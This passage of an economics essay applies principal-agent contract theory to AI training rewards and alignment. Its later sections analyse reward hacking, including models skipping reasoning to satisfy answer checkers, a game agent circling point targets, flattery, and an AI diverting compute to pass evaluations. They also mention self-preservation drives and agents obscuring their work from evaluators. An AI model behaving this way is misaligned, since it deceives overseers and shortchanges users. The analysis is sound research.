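The loss can be much larger than 29%. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an agent with limited resources whose reward covers only some of the things the principal values, and gives conditions under which continued optimisation of that reward makes the principal's utility arbitrarily low. In the square-root example, a neglected task is worth zero. If each task's benefit were instead the logarithm of the effort spent on it, the benefit from the neglected task would fall without limit as effort on it approached zero.

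### A precise measure of the wrong thing

The teacher's problem came from a missing measure. Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) shows that contracts that base pay on something other than the principal's objective generally fail to give first-best incentives, even when the agent is risk-neutral. Such a contract can reward the wrong actions even if its measure is free of noise.

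In his lecture, Holmström illustrates this with the Wells Fargo scandal. The bank pushed branch managers to sell more products to each customer and checked their figures daily. Some opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. He says the empty accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, while it paid $185 million in penalties and suffered far greater damage to its reputation.

In a simple version, the banker puts effort e₁ into genuine sales and e₂ into fake ones. The measure counts both, x = e₁ + e₂, but the bank benefits only from e₁. The banker's cost is ½e₁² + ½e₂². If he is paid a share α of the measure, he sets both efforts equal to α, so the joint surplus is α − α². This is highest at a share of ½, where it equals ¼. In the first-best he would make only genuine sales, for a surplus of ½. At a share of 1 the surplus is zero, because the cost of making fake sales cancels the net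 gain from genuine ones. When effort is costly, the bank can therefore limit the damage by weakening the incentive.

Suppose instead that effort has no cost and the banker has a fixed number of hours. If he can open 11 fake accounts in an hour but only 10 genuine ones, any positive payment per account makes him spend every hour on fakes. If he can open only 9 fake ones, he spends every hour on genuine accounts. Cutting the payment per account from $100 to a cent changes neither result, so to prevent fakes the bank has to fix the measure or stop using it.

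A slight reluctance to cheat makes weak incentives useful again. Faking earns the banker one extra payment an hour, so he stays honest as long as that payment is smaller than the value he places on an hour without cheating. Holmström allows for an agent with a moral dislike of manipulation, which is a cost, but not a cost of effort.

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) describes performance measures by two separate properties, distortion and risk. Without an effort cost, only distortion is hard to deal with. Suppose the principal of the agent with 2 units of attention has a very noisy measure of the whole benefit B, with a variance of 100. A share of 0.01 makes the agent strictly prefer the best split, (1, 1). With r = 2, the risk premium is only 0.01, compared with a benefit of 4. A perfect measure of one task would lead the agent to the split worth 2.83. So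 without an effort cost, a principal should choose a noisy measure of the whole benefit over an exact measure of part of it.

### Restricting outside activities

An employer can also influence how an agent spends time by banning alternatives to work. Holmström and Milgrom model an agent who can do personal business during working hours, and an employer who can forbid an activity but can't monitor how much of it the agent does. A ban on private telephone calls, for example, is easier to enforce than a rule limiting them to 2% of the working day.

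Let an hour of the agent's attention be worth p to the employer. The agent spends time on a personal activity until another hour there is worth no more to him than the incentive share α he would earn at work. The employer should permit the activity if its total value to the agent exceeds what the same hours would produce at work. This rule depends on the agent's private benefit from the activity and, as the article notes, on the cost of effort C only through its effect on α.

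We can therefore test it on an agent with no effort cost. Give the agent 2 units of attention, let p = 1, and let t units of personal business be worth √t to him. The employer can ban personal business and pay a flat wage, which produces 2 under the tie-breaking assumption. It can also permit personal business and pay a share of output to keep the agent from doing too much of it. The second policy exposes the agent to risk:

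- If output is hard to measure (rσ² = 2), the best share is about 0.57 and the joint surplus is 1.78, so the employer should ban personal business.
- If output is easy to measure (rσ² = 0.2), the best share is about 0.82 and the joint surplus is 2.17, so the employer should permit it.

Holmström and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why bureaucrats face more restrictions than salespeople on commission. The explanation doesn't assume that either group dislikes work, but it does assume that they have a use for free time, because otherwise the restrictions would be unnecessary.

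Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an AI agent in much the same position. The agent divides a fixed computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. It doesn't dislike work, and it values both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task. It diverts capacity until the profit lost by diverting a little more equals the gain in score. In the main version of the model, the owner can't enforce how the agent uses its capacity, so the kind of ban Holmstrom and Milgrom assume isn't available. Pinter also considers owners who pay for verification, which weakens the incentive to divert. If all firms verify more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the benefit.

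### Dividing tasks between agents

Holmström and Milgrom also ask how a principal should divide many small tasks between two identical agents. They conclude that the agents should not share responsibility for any task, and that one agent should take the tasks that are easy to measure while the other takes the rest. The agent with the easy-to-measure tasks should work harder and have stronger incentives.

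The case against joint responsibility depends on the cost of effort. Each agent's incentive share for a task must match the agent's marginal cost, so if two agents are jointly responsible for the task, both have to bear risk. With r = 2, σ² = 1 and a marginal cost of 0.5, the total risk premium is 0.25 with one agent and 0.5 with two. At a marginal cost of 0.1, the figures are 0.01 and 0.02. At zero, neither agent needs an incentive share, so joint responsibility adds no risk premium. The advantage of giving the two agents different workloads disappears for the same reason.

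Giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different agents can still be useful if the principal is going to reward the measured task anyway, because it protects the unmeasured one. Under a flat wage, splitting the tasks gains nothing, since a single agent with free effort does both properly under the tie-breaking assumption. Suppose two teachers have one unit of attention each, and the school pays one by test scores to teach basic skills and the other a flat wage to teach reasoning. The total value is 4, compared with 2.83 from a single teacher with 2 units and the same test-score incentive. The reasoning teacher still has no positive motive to work, but she has no incentive to shift her attention to basic skills either.

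This remedy requires tasks that can be separated. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that a worker can often trade quality for speed within a single task, and that their model exaggerates the principal's freedom to group tasks. Wang and Huang raise a similar difficulty for AI agents that use tools. Each interacting pair of tools adds at least one quality to check, such as whether the agent used one tool's output properly in another. If each tool has one quality of its own and every pair adds one more, 10 tools have 55 qualities and 20 tools have 210. Wang and Huang prove that the fraction of qualities evaluated tends to zero as the number of tools grows, unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of that number. This fraction counts every quality equally, though, so a small fraction could still include most of what the user cares about.

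Ownership also changes what an agent attends to. At the time of the article, managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically had no explicit incentives, while franchisees kept at least 90% of sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that a franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and would neglect current sales without a strong reward for them. A manager on a flat wage can balance current sales and long-term value as the company wishes, but stops working at t̄, where further effort becomes unpleasant. If effort did not become unpleasant before the manager ran out of time, a manager on a flat wage would work all the available time and bear no risk. A risk-averse franchisee would still need compensation for the restaurant's uncertain value, so on incentive grounds alone the company would have no reason to franchise.

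## Hidden-action problems that need no dislike of work

A manager who would happily work every available hour can still spend those hours in ways the principal wouldn't choose. He may buy supplies from a friend, expand a division because he likes running a large one, or reject a good project that might damage his reputation. For these problems to arise, he only has to care which action he takes for reasons other than pay, and to rank the actions differently from the principal.

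The cost function V(a) can describe an agent who does not dislike work, with no change to the constraints. Goldstein notes in his lecture slides *Moral Hazard* that the cost can be negative, which makes it a non-financial benefit, and that an agency problem exists if this benefit differs from the principal's. In *A Continuous-Time Agency Model of Optimal Contracting and Capital Structure*, DeMarzo and Sannikov use the phrase "a hidden action that leads to a private benefit" for both taking the firm's cash and withholding effort.

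On a flat wage, the agent takes the action with the lowest V(a), whatever the source of V. Hidden action is a problem when the principal would pay for a different action in the first-best. The earlier exceptions still apply. A risk-neutral agent with enough money can rent the business, and a severe penalty deters misconduct if some outcomes would prove it.

### The two-action example with a private benefit

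Suppose the agent in the two-action example has to order parts. The project has a 0.8 chance of success with parts from the best supplier and a 0.4 chance with parts from a friend. Placing either order takes the same few minutes, and the agent doesn't mind the work. But the agent gains 2 units of utility from giving the friend the order.

On a flat wage of 100, the agent gets 10 from choosing the best supplier and 12 from choosing the friend. To change that choice, the principal needs

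0.8u_S + 0.2u_F ≥ 0.4u_S + 0.6u_F + 2

so the agent's utility from pay must be 5 units higher after success than after failure. This is the same gap as with an effort cost of 2. The participation constraint now requires an average utility from pay of only 10, because the agent has no effort to be compensated for. Together these conditions give u_S = 11 and u_F = 6.

| | Effort cost of 2 | Private benefit of 2 |
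|---|---|---|
| Pay after success | 169 | 121 |
| Pay after failure | 64 | 36 |
| Average pay, hidden action | 148 | 104 |
| Wage, observable action | 144 | 100 |
| Agency cost | 4 | 4 |

Average pay is lower by 44, the amount that compensated the agent for toil, whether or not the principal can see the action. The agency cost is unchanged because it comes from the gap in pay, which depends only on how much the agent gains by taking the wrong action.

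The principal could also let the agent favour the friend and pay a lower wage. An agent who gets 2 from the favour will take the job for a flat wage of 64, but the principal's profit would then be 136 instead of 296. If the friend's parts succeeded 75% of the time, the profit would be 375 − 64 = 311. The principal would then allow the purchase even if it could forbid it, because the favour would cost it less than the higher wage the agent would otherwise need.

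### Perquisites

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, study an owner who runs a firm and sells part of it to outsiders. He can spend the firm's money on things he enjoys, such as a better office, gifts to charity, purchases from friends, or "a larger than optimal computer to play with". While he owns the whole firm, a dollar spent this way costs him a dollar. If he keeps 95% of the shares, it costs him 95 cents, so he spends more.

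Suppose a firm would be worth 100 if its owner spent nothing on perquisites, and spending F on them gives him enjoyment worth 4√F. A sole owner spends until another dollar adds only a dollar's worth of enjoyment, at F = 4. An owner with a share α of the firm spends until another dollar adds only α dollars' worth, at F = 4/α².

| Share the owner keeps | Spending on perquisites | Value of the firm | Owner's wealth plus enjoyment |
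|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.00 | 96.00 | 104.00 |
| 95% | 4.43 | 95.57 | 103.99 |
| 80% | 6.25 | 93.75 | 103.75 |
| 50% | 16.00 | 84.00 | 100.00 |

The owner bears the loss himself if buyers foresee what he will do. A buyer who expected the firm to stay worth 96 would pay 48 for half of it, but the stake would then be worth only 42. The owner would come out ahead, with 106 in wealth and enjoyment combined. Buyers who foresee the extra spending pay 42, which leaves the owner with 84 in wealth, 12 less than before. He gets 8 more in enjoyment from the spending, so his net loss is 4. He sells only if he has a use for the cash that is worth more than 4 to him.

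This explains why a manager might ask for supervision. The owner who sells half would pay up to 4 for an auditor who could keep his spending at its old level, because buyers would then pay 48 for the shares. If he kept 95%, he would pay only about a cent on the same scale. A hired manager with no shares loses nothing when the firm spends another dollar on his comfort, so in this example a flat wage does not limit his perquisites, and something else must, such as a budget or a board.

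Nobody in the example is risk-averse or dislikes work. But Jensen and Meckling think the most important conflict in real firms is probably the manager's declining incentive to look for profitable new ventures, rather than perquisites like those in the example. He may avoid such ventures because they take too much trouble to manage. They count avoiding that trouble as another benefit of the job, which makes shirking a kind of perquisite.

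Ma and Shleifer (2025) list low effort alongside self-dealing, perquisites, and excessive growth and diversification as conflicts between managers and shareholders. A manager who builds too large a company may be working very hard. The remedy depends on what the manager wants. Berle and Means, who worried about self-dealing, relied on the law. Jensen and Meckling proposed financial incentives against perquisites, and Jensen later turned to debt and takeovers to limit excessive growth.

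### Private benefits and access to finance

In *Financial Intermediation, Loanable Funds, and the Real Sector* (Holmstrom and Tirole, 1997), the agent is an entrepreneur who borrows to fund a project. He can run it well, or run it in a way that gives him a private benefit but lowers its chance of success. Everyone is risk-neutral, and nobody can end up with negative cash. Holmstrom and Tirole note that one can also read the private benefit as the opportunity cost of managing the project diligently, so their results don't depend on which reading is right.

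Suppose the project costs 350 and returns 500 if it succeeds. As before, the chance of success is 0.8 if the entrepreneur runs it well and 0.4 if he doesn't. Running it badly gives him a private benefit he values at 60. Investors only need to get their money back on average. The well-run project returns 400 on average, 50 more than it costs, while the badly run one loses 90 even after counting the private benefit.

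The entrepreneur runs the project well only if his payment after success, R_f, satisfies

0.8R_f ≥ 0.4R_f + 60

so he must receive at least 150. That leaves investors at most 350 after success, or 280 on average. Holmstrom and Tirole call this the pledgeable income, the most that the entrepreneur can promise investors without losing his own reason to run the project well. Since investors will put up no more than 280, he has to supply the other 70 himself. An entrepreneur with savings of 50 can't start the project, even though it is worth more than it costs.

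If the private benefit were zero, investors could receive up to 400 on average, so they would fund the whole 350 and the entrepreneur would need no savings. He would still receive the project's surplus of 50. Since that payment would depend on success, he would strictly prefer to run the project well, and the result would hold without the tie-breaking assumption.

A bank that monitors the entrepreneur can partly substitute for his savings. Suppose the bank can prevent the worst abuses by spending 20 on monitoring, which lowers the entrepreneur's best private benefit from 60 to 20. Outsiders cannot verify whether the bank monitors. The entrepreneur now needs only 50 after success. The bank also needs 50 after success, because otherwise it would skip the monitoring and keep the 20. Ordinary investors can receive the remaining 400 after success, or 320 on average. The bank expects to receive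 40, half of which covers its monitoring, so if banks compete it will also contribute 20 to the project. The entrepreneur's own contribution falls from 70 to 10.

The model therefore still includes a costly task, but the monitor performs it. Holmstrom and Tirole use this arrangement to explain why firms with little capital suffer most in a credit crunch. Those firms cannot borrow without monitoring, and banks can credibly monitor them only if the banks have their own money at stake.

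### Projects, diverted cash, reputation and advice

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) consider an agent who proposes a project to a principal, who can refuse it. The agent's wage is constant, and each project gives him a private benefit, which may include perks, training or a chance to show his ability. Suppose the principal's favourite project would earn her 100, while the agent's favourite would earn her 60 on average. If she hasn't looked into the projects herself, she does best to approve his proposal, because a project chosen blindly could be disastrous. He therefore makes the decision, although she has formal authority.

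The principal and the agent both have to put effort into learning about the projects, which creates the article's main trade-off. Close supervision gives the principal more control, but it discourages the agent from investigating because she is likely to overrule him. If investigating took the agent no effort, he would always have a proposal ready and the trade-off would disappear. The principal would still lose 40 on average whenever she approved his proposal unchecked.

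In the basic model of *Optimal Long-Term Financial Contracting* (DeMarzo and Fishman, 2007), the agent can divert the firm's cash flows. Suppose he keeps only 60 cents of each dollar he takes because hiding the money wastes the rest. To keep him honest, the contract must give him at least 60 cents for each extra dollar he reports. He would need the same incentive if idling saved him 60 cents' worth of effort for each dollar the firm lost, so the diversion model can also represent withheld effort. DeMarzo and Fishman show that a combination of long-term debt, a credit line and equity can implement the best multi-period contract. In DeMarzo and Sannikov's version, the investor can also end the project.

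Managers may also care about what a project reveals about them. In *Managerial Incentives and Capital Management*, Holmström and Ricart i Costa (1986) model a manager whose investments affect both the firm's profits and the market's opinion of his talent. Suppose he could earn 100 elsewhere today, and a new project would change that to either 150 or 50 with equal probability. With square-root utility, his average utility would fall from 10 to 9.66, so he turns the project down even if it would be very profitable for the firm. If the firm insures him with a wage that can rise to 150 but never fall below 100, his average utility from the project is 11.12. He then wants to invest even when the project would lose money, so the firm has to ration his capital.

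Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study an adviser who knows something the decision-maker doesn't. Strictly, this is a problem of hidden knowledge, but it also comes from conflicting preferences. Suppose the ideal budget for a programme is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the adviser, who knows the ideal figure, always wants 0.1 more. He can't credibly report the exact figure, because he would have a reason to exaggerate if the decision-maker believed him. At most, he can credibly say whether the figure is below or above 0.3, and the decision-maker then sets a budget of 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who knows that the figure is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both budgets, so he has no reason to lie. Giving advice takes no effort in this model, but the adviser still can't credibly share most of what he knows because he wants a larger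 budget than the decision-maker does.

### Disagreement about risk alone

A conflict can arise even when neither party cares about the action itself. In *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968), Robert Wilson asks when a group that shares a risky payoff can make decisions as though it were one person. Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, applies similar reasoning to a principal and an agent. Harris and Raviv contrast their own model with earlier ones, including Ross's, in which the parties can disagree only about risk.

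Performance pay creates this disagreement when the principal is risk-neutral. Suppose an agent with square-root utility receives half the payoff and can choose between a safe 150 and an even chance of 0 or 400. The principal prefers the gamble because it averages 200, but the agent prefers the safe project because it gives him a utility of √75 = 8.66, compared with an average of 7.07 from the gamble.

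A flat wage makes the agent indifferent between the projects, so the agent no longer has a reason to choose the safe one and, by the tie-breaking assumption, chooses the gamble. A flat wage also shares risk efficiently here, so the principal gives up nothing to get the better project.

If the principal is risk-averse too, an efficient contract usually leaves some risk with the agent, who then has views of his own about projects. Sometimes those views match the principal's. Take the earlier linear model, in which a risky income is worth its average minus half of r times its variance, and let r be 1 for the principal and 3 for the agent. The efficient contract gives the agent a quarter of the payoff, plus or minus a fixed sum. Apart from that sum, a project with average μ and variance σ² is worth this much to each of them:

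- Agent: ¼ × (μ − 0.375σ²)
- Principal: ¾ × (μ − 0.375σ²)

They rank every project the same way. The agent is more averse to risk but bears less of it, and the two differences cancel.

Ross identifies the pairs of utility functions for which this works whatever the projects are. Each party's risk tolerance (the inverse of risk aversion) must be linear in wealth, with the same slope for both. Efficient contracts are then linear in the payoff. Wilson had also studied groups whose members hold different beliefs about luck. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) corrected his main result in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, showing that linear sharing is sufficient but not necessary for such a group to form a syndicate.

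Other pairs of utility functions can produce a real agency cost. Let the principal's utility be the natural logarithm of what she keeps, and the agent's the square root of his pay. One efficient way to divide each payoff is to let the principal keep ten times the square root of the agent's pay:

| Payoff | Agent's pay | Principal keeps | Agent's utility | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
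| 75 | 25 | 50 | 5 | 3.91 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 4.61 |
| 416 | 256 | 160 | 16 | 5.08 |

Suppose a cautious project yields 200 nine times in ten, and a bold one yields 200 only one time in ten. When either project doesn't yield 200, it is equally likely to yield 75 or 416. Under this division of the payoff, the agent's average utility is 10.05 from the cautious project and 10.45 from the bold one, while the principal's is 4.59 from the cautious project and 4.50 from the bold one. The first-best combines this division with the cautious project, but an unwatched agent would choose the bold one. To prevent that, the principal has to accept a less efficient division of risk.

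This disagreement is about which risk to take, and it wouldn't lead the agent to withhold free effort. Ross shows that attitudes to risk don't matter if one action gives the highest payoff whatever luck brings. If effort is free and always raises output, the highest level of effort is such an action, so both parties prefer it as long as each one's share rises with the payoff.

### The value of monitoring and information

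Once the agent can gain a private benefit, the principal again has a reason to pay for information. In the example with the friend's parts, seeing the order would save the principal 4.

Noisy evidence also has value, as Holmström's informativeness principle predicts. Suppose an inspector examines the parts and correctly identifies the supplier 60% of the time, independently of whether the project succeeds. This is only slightly better than a coin toss. The cheapest contract now pays as follows:

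| | Inspector names the best supplier | Inspector names the friend |
|---|---|---|
| Project succeeds | 121 | 108 |
| Project fails | 72 | 23 |

Average pay falls from 104 to 103, so the inspection is worth 1 to the principal. The inspection would be worth nothing without the private benefit.

The proof that Holmström's μ, the multiplier on the incentive constraint, is not zero also applies here. If μ were zero, pay would be flat and the agent would order from the friend. But μ can be negative when the choice of action is continuous. A manager who enjoys expansion wants more of it than the shareholders do, so his V′ is negative at the level they want. The best contract then pays him more when the results are evidence that he limited expansion.

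Dismissal threats work in the same way. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, let workers enjoy their jobs but be able to gain e a year from some forbidden activity, such as selling the firm's stock on the side. The wage that keeps them honest becomes:

w = w̄ + (e/q)(r + b/u)

The required wage no longer includes the separate e that compensated workers for effort, but it still includes the same premium, which gives workers something to lose if they are dismissed. With the figures used earlier and e = 10, unemployment is 6.7%, compared with 10% when e is a cost of effort. Unemployment is lower because removing the separate e reduces the required wage, so firms can hire more people before that wage reaches what a worker produces.

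An AI agent with no cost of effort may also prefer some actions to others. The drive for self-preservation that Rauba and colleagues discuss would count as a private benefit. Pinter assumes an agent that values its score on an unauthorised task, which is also a private benefit. Monitoring can be worthwhile even if neither agent dislikes computation.

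## Why a training reward is not a wage

Pinter's agent values its score on an unauthorised task, and a real AI model would most likely get such a preference from training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a program or another model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score, called the training reward, is like pay in that good work earns more of it, but its function is to guide these adjustments.

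A wage influences an agent whose preferences are already fixed. In Rauba and colleagues' goldmine example, a bonus of 100 for finding gold makes the miner work hard. If the owner withdrew the bonus, the miner would shirk again, because he would still dislike digging as much. A training reward makes a lasting change to what the model does. After deployment, the model keeps producing the kind of response that scored well, although nobody is rewarding it.

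Human agents come with their own utility functions, whereas the designer sets an AI agent's goal. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) calls this a seemingly critical difference between the two fields. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) likewise points out that designers can program or train an AI agent's "utility", which gives them more control than an employer has.

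### A constant reward teaches nothing

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the standard formula for the average direction in which training moves the parameters, called the policy gradient:

∇J = E[R(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x)]

- J is the average reward, and ∇ is the rate of change as the parameters change.
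- R(x, y) is the reward for the response.
- ∇log π(y | x) is the direction that makes response y more likely.

The algorithm samples a response and pushes the parameters towards making it more likely, in proportion to its reward. If every response earns the same reward k, then for any prompt the average push is:

E[k · ∇log π] = k · Σ π · (∇π/π) = k · ∇Σπ = k · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so making some responses more likely makes others less likely by the same total. If every response gets the same reward, the rewards' effects on the parameters therefore cancel out.

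Suppose a model finishes a task 30% of the time and gives up early 70% of the time, and its only parameter is the log-odds of finishing. Each finished attempt pushes the parameter up by 0.7 times the reward, and each abandoned one pushes it down by 0.3 times the reward. If both earn 1, the average push is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. The average push is 0.21 if only finishing earns 1, and also if finishing earns 101 and giving up earns 100, because it depends only on the difference between the two rewards. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) credits Williams (1992) with the general result that subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average push unchanged.

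The left side of Holmström's equation for a worker's choice of effort, ∫ U(s(x)) f_a(x, a) dx, has the same form as the training formula. It is zero under a flat wage for the same reason that the training formula is zero under a constant reward. But the right side of his equation is the marginal cost of effort, V′(a), which drives effort to the minimum. The training formula has no such term, so a model that gave up 70% of the time before training on a constant reward will still do so afterwards.

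When a worker has no cost of effort, an employer can pay a flat wage and rely on the tie-breaking assumption, which says that an indifferent worker does what the employer prefers. A developer cannot use this solution, because training contains no step at which an indifferent model picks what the developer prefers.

### Exceptions to the zero

The average push is zero, but a single batch of responses can still move the parameters. If two of four sampled attempts finish, a constant reward of 1 pushes the model towards finishing by 0.2, and if none do, it pushes the other way by 0.3. These pushes make the model drift at random. Many methods remove this drift by subtracting the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt, so the push is exactly zero when all the rewards are equal. *DAPO* (2025), which presents an open-source training system, discards prompts on which the sampled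 answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the remaining prompts fill a batch. Such prompts are common. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, eight independent attempts will all succeed 43% of the time.

A constant reward per step differs from a constant reward per task, much as an hourly wage differs from a fixed fee. If a response of length |y| earns k·|y|, the gradient of expected reward is k times the gradient of average length, so a positive k trains the model to write longer responses and a negative k trains it to write shorter ones. Using a negative k is one way to give a model something like a cost of effort.

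Developers often add other terms to the objective, usually a penalty for moving the model away from the base model, the version it started from. The penalty is a number β times the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a known solution for maximising the reward R minus this penalty, which multiplies each response's probability under the base model by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to total 1. A constant reward multiplies every probability by the same factor, which the rescaling cancels, leaving the base model. So if earlier training had moved the model away from the base, a constant reward would let the penalty pull it back. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes that the KL penalty dominates the update on maths problems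 where every sampled answer earns the same reward.

The cancellation can also fail when the responses come from a slightly different version of the model than the one being trained, as happens in most large training systems. The algorithm corrects for this by weighting each response by the ratio of its probabilities under the two versions, and it often caps large ratios to keep training stable. Han and Hu show that with capped ratios, adding a constant to every reward changes the average push. Suppose the version that writes the responses finishes 30% of the time and the version being trained finishes 50% of the time. With a cap of 1.2, a constant reward of 1 pushes the model towards giving up by 0.07. This push comes entirely from the cap, and subtracting the group's average reward removes it.

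A random reward has the same average for every response, so a model should learn as little from it as from a constant reward. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses reports that random rewards nevertheless raised the maths scores of some Qwen models. Some researchers suspect that the training reinforced answers the models had memorised from a contaminated benchmark, and others attribute the gains to the cap on the ratios. Under both explanations, the reward carried no information about which answers were right.

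### The need for a measure

To teach a model something new with rewards, a developer has to measure something about its responses, because the reward must vary with them. An employer can sometimes avoid measurement by paying a flat sum. In Holmström and Milgrom's example, a homeowner pays a contractor this way, and the contractor still does a useful amount of work on every part of the job. The developer's nearest equivalent is to leave the model untrained on the task, which makes sense only if the model already does the task well.

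If the measure covers only part of what the developer wants, training pushes the model towards that part. Nothing in the formula refers to effort, so this happens whether or not the model dislikes work. The result can still look like shirking. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes a geometry problem on which a model answered 40 with no reasoning. The checker looked only at the final answer and rewarded it. Training then made answers without reasoning more likely, and it would also have reinforced ten pages of irrelevant working that ended in 40.

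Making the reward small may not limit the damage. An agent with no cost of effort puts all its effort into the measured task even for a share of 0.001. Many training methods behave similarly because they divide reward differences by the spread of rewards within the group, so a gap of 0.001 has about the same effect on training as a gap of 1.

Without that rescaling, the KL penalty does reduce the effect of a weak reward. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the base model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%. With β = 1, rewards of 1 for the slanted answer and 2 for the neutral one raise the neutral share to 23%, while rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%. The penalty works like the teacher's cost of departing from her preferred split of time. It applies to change in any direction, including towards less work, and the developer chooses its size.

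Noise in the measure is less of a problem than it is for a wage. A risk-averse worker wants compensation for uncertain pay, but nobody has to compensate a model for an uncertain reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers that supply rewards. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of right ones, at random. The gap in average reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to

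J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A checker that accepts 30% of all answers, right or wrong, has J = 0 and gives right and wrong answers the same average reward. When J is above zero, the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and a Qwen model's maths score still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% without the flips. Tolerance varies, though, and a Llama model collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped.

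Checker errors that depend on the response do much more harm than errors that don't. In a controlled arithmetic task, researchers made the checker accept responses because they contained the word "python". The model trained with this checker got 0.6% of answers right, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. Gupta and Joshi report that the damage in these experiments depended on how large an advantage the trigger gave and how often the model produced it before training. Training can reinforce only what the model already does at least occasionally, whereas a worker can read a bonus scheme, spot a loophole and use it on the first day.

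### Reward hacking as a multitask problem

Wang and Huang treat the gap between measure and objective as a version of the Holmström–Milgrom model:

| Holmström and Milgrom | Wang and Huang |
|---|---|
| Employer | Designer of the AI system |
| Worker | AI agent |
| Tasks | Qualities of the output, such as accuracy and brevity |
| Performance measures | Qualities that the evaluation covers |
| Incentive shares | Reward weights, r_i |
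| Cost of effort | Fixed budget of resources, B |
| Cost of risk | None |

Wang and Huang list five assumptions that they think no alignment researcher could deny. Output has several qualities, the evaluation covers fewer of them than there are, the agent responds to evaluation, its resources are finite, and combining tools adds further qualities. They also need a stronger assumption about behaviour: that the agent acts as though it gave each quality a weight of λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i, where w_i is its value to the principal and r_i is zero if the evaluation misses it. Dividing this weight by w_i gives what they call the distortion index:

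D_i = λ·r_i/w_i + (1 − λ)

Suppose λ = 0.5, and the people who rate a chatbot's answers give pleasantness 1.5 times its proper weight and accuracy 0.8 times. The indices are then 1.25 for pleasantness, 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for anything the raters overlook. Wang and Huang predict flattery in such cases, and padding where longer answers score better. They also predict that giving the same model more tools will lower the quality of whatever the evaluation misses. They propose that designers compute the index before deployment, using the reward model's derivatives to find r_i and expert judgment to find w_i.

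The central result, that uncovered qualities get too little effort, is sound given the assumptions. The index is less reliable, because a covered quality does not always get too much effort when its index is above 1, as Wang and Huang claim it does. For example, if three qualities are equally valuable and each is worth the square root of the effort spent on it, the best way to split a budget of 3 is 1 each. Let λ be 0.5, and suppose the evaluation gives the first two qualities weights of 1.1 and 10 and does not cover the third. The first quality then has an index of 1.05 but gets only 0.10 units of effort, because the second gets 2.87. A designer would have to compare each index with all the others.

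They also claim that wider evaluation and better-internalised goals are complements, so each makes the other more valuable. Their inequality implies the opposite. An agent with λ = 0 already serves the principal fully, so wider evaluation would add nothing.

The proposed method for estimating λ has a more basic problem, because it treats the evaluation as a wage. It compares how the agent behaves with and without evaluation. That would work for the miner, who shirks when the bonus stops. But a model that learned to flatter in training may flatter just as much when nobody is scoring it. The comparison would then put λ at zero, even though the distortion is still there.

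Wang and Huang consider the objection that a single score for the whole output could cover every quality at once. They reply that one number can control only one direction of change. But one direction is enough if the score equals the principal's objective, because it would then lead the agent to the best split. Nobody has such a score for most tasks, but that doesn't show that no single score could work.

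Wang and Huang ran no tests and leave experiments to future work. Nadaf's (2026) *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, includes an index based on theirs but reversed, so that a high value marks a quality the evaluation misses. None of the experiments Nadaf lists checks whether the index predicts what a trained model will do. Wang and Huang also conjecture, without a full proof, that beyond some level of capability an agent will spend resources on making its output harder to evaluate, and that a more capable agent could then leave the principal worse off.

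### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compared reward design with contracts in 2018. A complete contract would set the agent's pay for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts have gaps because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and courts can't verify some terms. Rewards have gaps for similar reasons, because designers overlook cases, engineering is expensive, and nobody knows how to train on some rewards. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game. The system stayed active, circling the targets that earned points, but never finished the race.

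Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow two remedies from economics, and both work differently when a training reward replaces a wage. They cite Holmström and Milgrom's advice to pay teachers a fixed salary, and suggest that AI designers may sometimes do better to leave an easily measured outcome unrewarded. A salaried teacher still teaches, but a model that gets no reward for an outcome just keeps its existing habits. The other remedy is to sell the firm to the agent, which relies on the agent already wanting money. The AI equivalent, as they acknowledge, is to give the system the true human utility function, which is the original alignment problem.

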